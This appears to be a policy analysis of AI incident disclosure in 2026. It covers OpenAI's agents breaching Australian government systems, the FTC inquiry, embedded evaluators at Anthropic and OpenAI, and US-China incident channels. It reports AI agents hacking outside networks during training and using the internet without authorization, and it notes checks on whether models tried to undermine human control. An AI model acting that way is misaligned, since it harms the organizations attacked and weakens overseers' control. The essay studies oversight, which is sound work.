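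Disclosure had consequences for OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24 and called it "unacceptable", and a Senate inquiry asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The government set up a task force, began examining whether the hack broke Australian law, and is preparing AI legislation for 2027. Officials were asking reasonable questions about a break-in, and much of the criticism concerned the delay, so none of this looks like an arbitrary reprisal.

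The Australian government had its own problems with disclosure. News of the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. On September 18 the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to finish securing the system. But a company and a government both embarrassed by an incident can also agree to keep it quiet, so a reporting law should give the public a right to a summary after a fixed period.

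OpenAI says it now notifies victims even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. KBC reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, helped by an alarm that goes off when a model in training uses the internet in an unauthorized way. That is a large improvement on 29 days, though parliament was investigating the company at the time. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting because it would set "clear expectations". OpenAI has already been hurt by disclosing its own incidents, so it has an obvious interest in a rule that binds competitors too, but the argument is still sound.

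Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. This may well be true, but Australian officials can't tell from the statement whether Anthropic's models behaved better or its search was less thorough. Searching is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and a company with less money or under less pressure could decide to review far less.

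### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Australia learned about the breach because OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has demanded information from developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. The FTC is examining possible unfair or deceptive acts and can seek civil penalties, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

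In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing a source who spoke to Axios, that the agency also plans to question top executives. The subpoenas are the agency's latest known step.

A subpoena raises d. To keep hiding an incident, a manager who left it out of public reports would now also have to leave it out of the documents the company's lawyers send to the FTC, which is legally much riskier. But the inquiry may raise r as well. Investigators looking for deception compare what a company told its customers with what it did, so a developer that published a detailed account of its safeguards has given them more claims to test than one that published generalities. Like the Fable 5 order, the inquiry gives company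 lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer safety reports.

Developers also have little basis for predicting how the agency will act, because it has not said publicly which testing practices it would consider unfair. The rest of the government has sent mixed signals. Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" in September and signed the White House Accord, which relies on companies to police themselves, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a developer that wants to tell the force about a weakness would first want a written answer on whether his investigators could use what it said.

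The inquiry shows no clear sign of retaliation so far. It covers OpenAI, which cooperated with the administration over GPT-5.6, as well as Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court. Both companies had disclosed that their agents attacked outside organizations, which gives a consumer protection agency a reasonable subject to investigate.

State lawsuits also affect what a developer expects to happen if it discloses an incident. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law by the time of the subpoenas. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued in November, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the states learned of most of those incidents from OpenAI, other developers may conclude that candid reports will be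 used as evidence to sue them. A company shouldn't escape responsibility by confessing, but courts and regulators could be more lenient about an incident it reported promptly than about one it hid.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS, reports that the FTC also planned to request information from METR, an outside evaluator. Employees may speak less openly to a METR researcher if they think her notes will go to a federal agency, and executives may let her see less. The FTC could reduce this risk by asking the developers for the original records and requesting evaluators' interview notes only if it had evidence that a developer had concealed something.

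### Six days at OpenAI

METR's examination of the Hugging Face breach tested how much outsiders can learn inside a developer. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Not For Private Gain recounts that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This was so much to read that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

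The visit still gave the public an account of the agents' behavior that OpenAI had not written. But it took place after OpenAI had announced the breach, and it covered one week that OpenAI had already identified as important. An examination like this can show whether a disclosure is accurate, but it is unlikely to uncover an incident the company never mentioned. OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, for disputed reasons, and that employee's successor may be more guarded.

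Outside tests of a finished model wouldn't have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose well before any release, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who receives a model a week before launch can't see which test environments the monitoring software doesn't cover.

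### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with standing access inside a developer. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The promised access was "employee-like", meaning close to what staff doing similar work have.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR, an outside evaluator, had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters article on NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company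 hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

A separate METR project shows what an outsider can learn with good access. From mid-August to late October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

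METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, saying that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and had a strong interest in avoiding the criticism. Its inability to stop METR from publishing is good evidence that METR is independent.

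Readers can check very little of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full.

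McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost anything about how a developer improves its models. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence that Anthropic had removed. Governments could also have a few cleared officials read the full version, if the law barred those officials from sharing it with agencies that buy from Anthropic or punish the company.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

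OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, also with restricted access. The published terms differ in several ways from METR's terms at Anthropic.

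| Evaluator | People and time | What the developer withholds or controls | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Which employees the team may freely talk to, and material too sensitive or difficult to share | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
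| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Which staff Transluce sends, and which models and tests they see | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. This rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets managers delay publication of an unwelcome fact by not confirming it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's further condition that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

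Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

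Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right, since Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Starting with narrow projects is still a sensible way for a company to learn which disclosures cause harm. OpenAI could make the gap between the pilots and the pledge easier to judge by publishing a date for full access.

The arrangement with Transluce addresses a weakness of OpenAI's board by giving the Safety and Security Committee information that OpenAI's managers haven't edited. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can complain directly to the committee about access. However, the managers will have chosen which models and tests Transluce sees.

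### Who pays the evaluators

Some evaluators have business reasons to please the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this job. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its managers could still want to protect a growing partnership.

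Goodfire's work for OpenAI is aimed mainly at OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may be useful for finding faults in a model, but a government should give it less weight than a report written for the public.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot. But METR uses access and computing credits that developers provide, and every evaluator depends on developers to choose it and invite it back. A regulator could weaken that dependence by keeping a list of qualified groups, assigning one to each developer, and funding the evaluations with a fee that all developers pay.

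The value of these programs to governments depends on whether they make concealed incidents easier to find. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can report on incidents and company practices. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine human control during internal use, which might reveal episodes that OpenAI missed or did not report. None of the pilots at OpenAI is described as checking whether the company reports its incidents on time, which it failed to do in the Medicare case.

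### Paul Christiano's two roles

A person both sides trust could help where documents don't. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, also advises the US government on technology. He attends board meetings of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

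Christiano seems willing to criticize OpenAI. A day after joining the board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. In the disclosure model, he could lower r by explaining an incident to officials before they assumed the worst. He could also raise d, because executives would know that a director with government contacts might find out what they had hidden.

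His two roles would conflict just when he was most useful. Suppose an official asks him whether the government should restrict an OpenAI model, and he knows from the committee about a weakness that the company hasn't reported. He can't give complete advice without revealing OpenAI's confidential information. Competitors such as Anthropic might also tell the government less if they thought an OpenAI director could see the information.

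The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means stepping aside from the affected decisions. No recusal terms for Christiano appear to be public. Strict terms would keep him out of government decisions about OpenAI and its competitors, and away from those competitors' confidential files. But with so few leading developers, an adviser under such terms could say little about any of them. Looser terms would let him explain technical facts to officials, with a written record, but not recommend action for or against a particular company. He would be more useful under the looser terms, but they would rely more on his judgment.

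The government has not been consistent about such ties. It reportedly asked a CAISI director to leave over his past job at Anthropic, yet Christiano advises the government while serving on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. An adviser has much less power than a CAISI director, which may justify the difference. If the government published its rules, Anthropic could judge whether the difference is justified. Christiano wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a better basis for trust than one director's character.

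### Assurances to foreign governments

Foreign governments have to decide whether to trust both a US developer and Washington. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Suppose a US developer's agents break into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, and Washington tells Beijing that it was an accident, citing the findings of the developer's security unit.

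Beijing knows that Washington can put pressure on that unit through classified contracts, security clearances and export controls. It also expects that US officials would call a deliberate operation an accident. Hearing them call it an accident therefore gives Beijing no reason to change its mind, because an honest government would say the same thing after a real accident. Washington has the same problem with assurances from Chinese developers, since Chinese law requires organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work.

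Even Australia, a close US ally, checked OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach. Information Age's timeline shows that Services Australia staff searched the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done no more than the company described. China could do the same after a break-in. The victim's logs can confirm which files an agent opened, but not why someone started the agent.

A warning is more convincing when the sender loses something by giving it. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australia might never have found, and an intelligence service would rarely reveal an operation that was still secret. If the US told China about a breach before Chinese investigators noticed it, and gave enough detail to fix the vulnerability, that would be better evidence of an accident than an explanation sent after China complained. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a government might reveal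 a minor operation to protect a larger one.

Washington's power over developers makes its account of past events less believable, but it also makes its promises about future conduct more believable. If Beijing asks Washington to stop a developer's agents from attacking a network, the Fable 5 order shows that a US agency can get a developer to shut down its models within hours. China can then watch whether the attacks end. The channel is therefore better suited to requests for action than to explanations of motive.

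To make the explanations credible as well, the two governments would need an assessor that neither can direct. A testing institute from a third country could examine a developer's records in a secure room and tell both governments only whether the records are consistent with an accident. The developer would worry about exposing its secrets, and US officials might cite export controls to refuse. They would be more likely to agree if China accepted the same inspection of its own developers.
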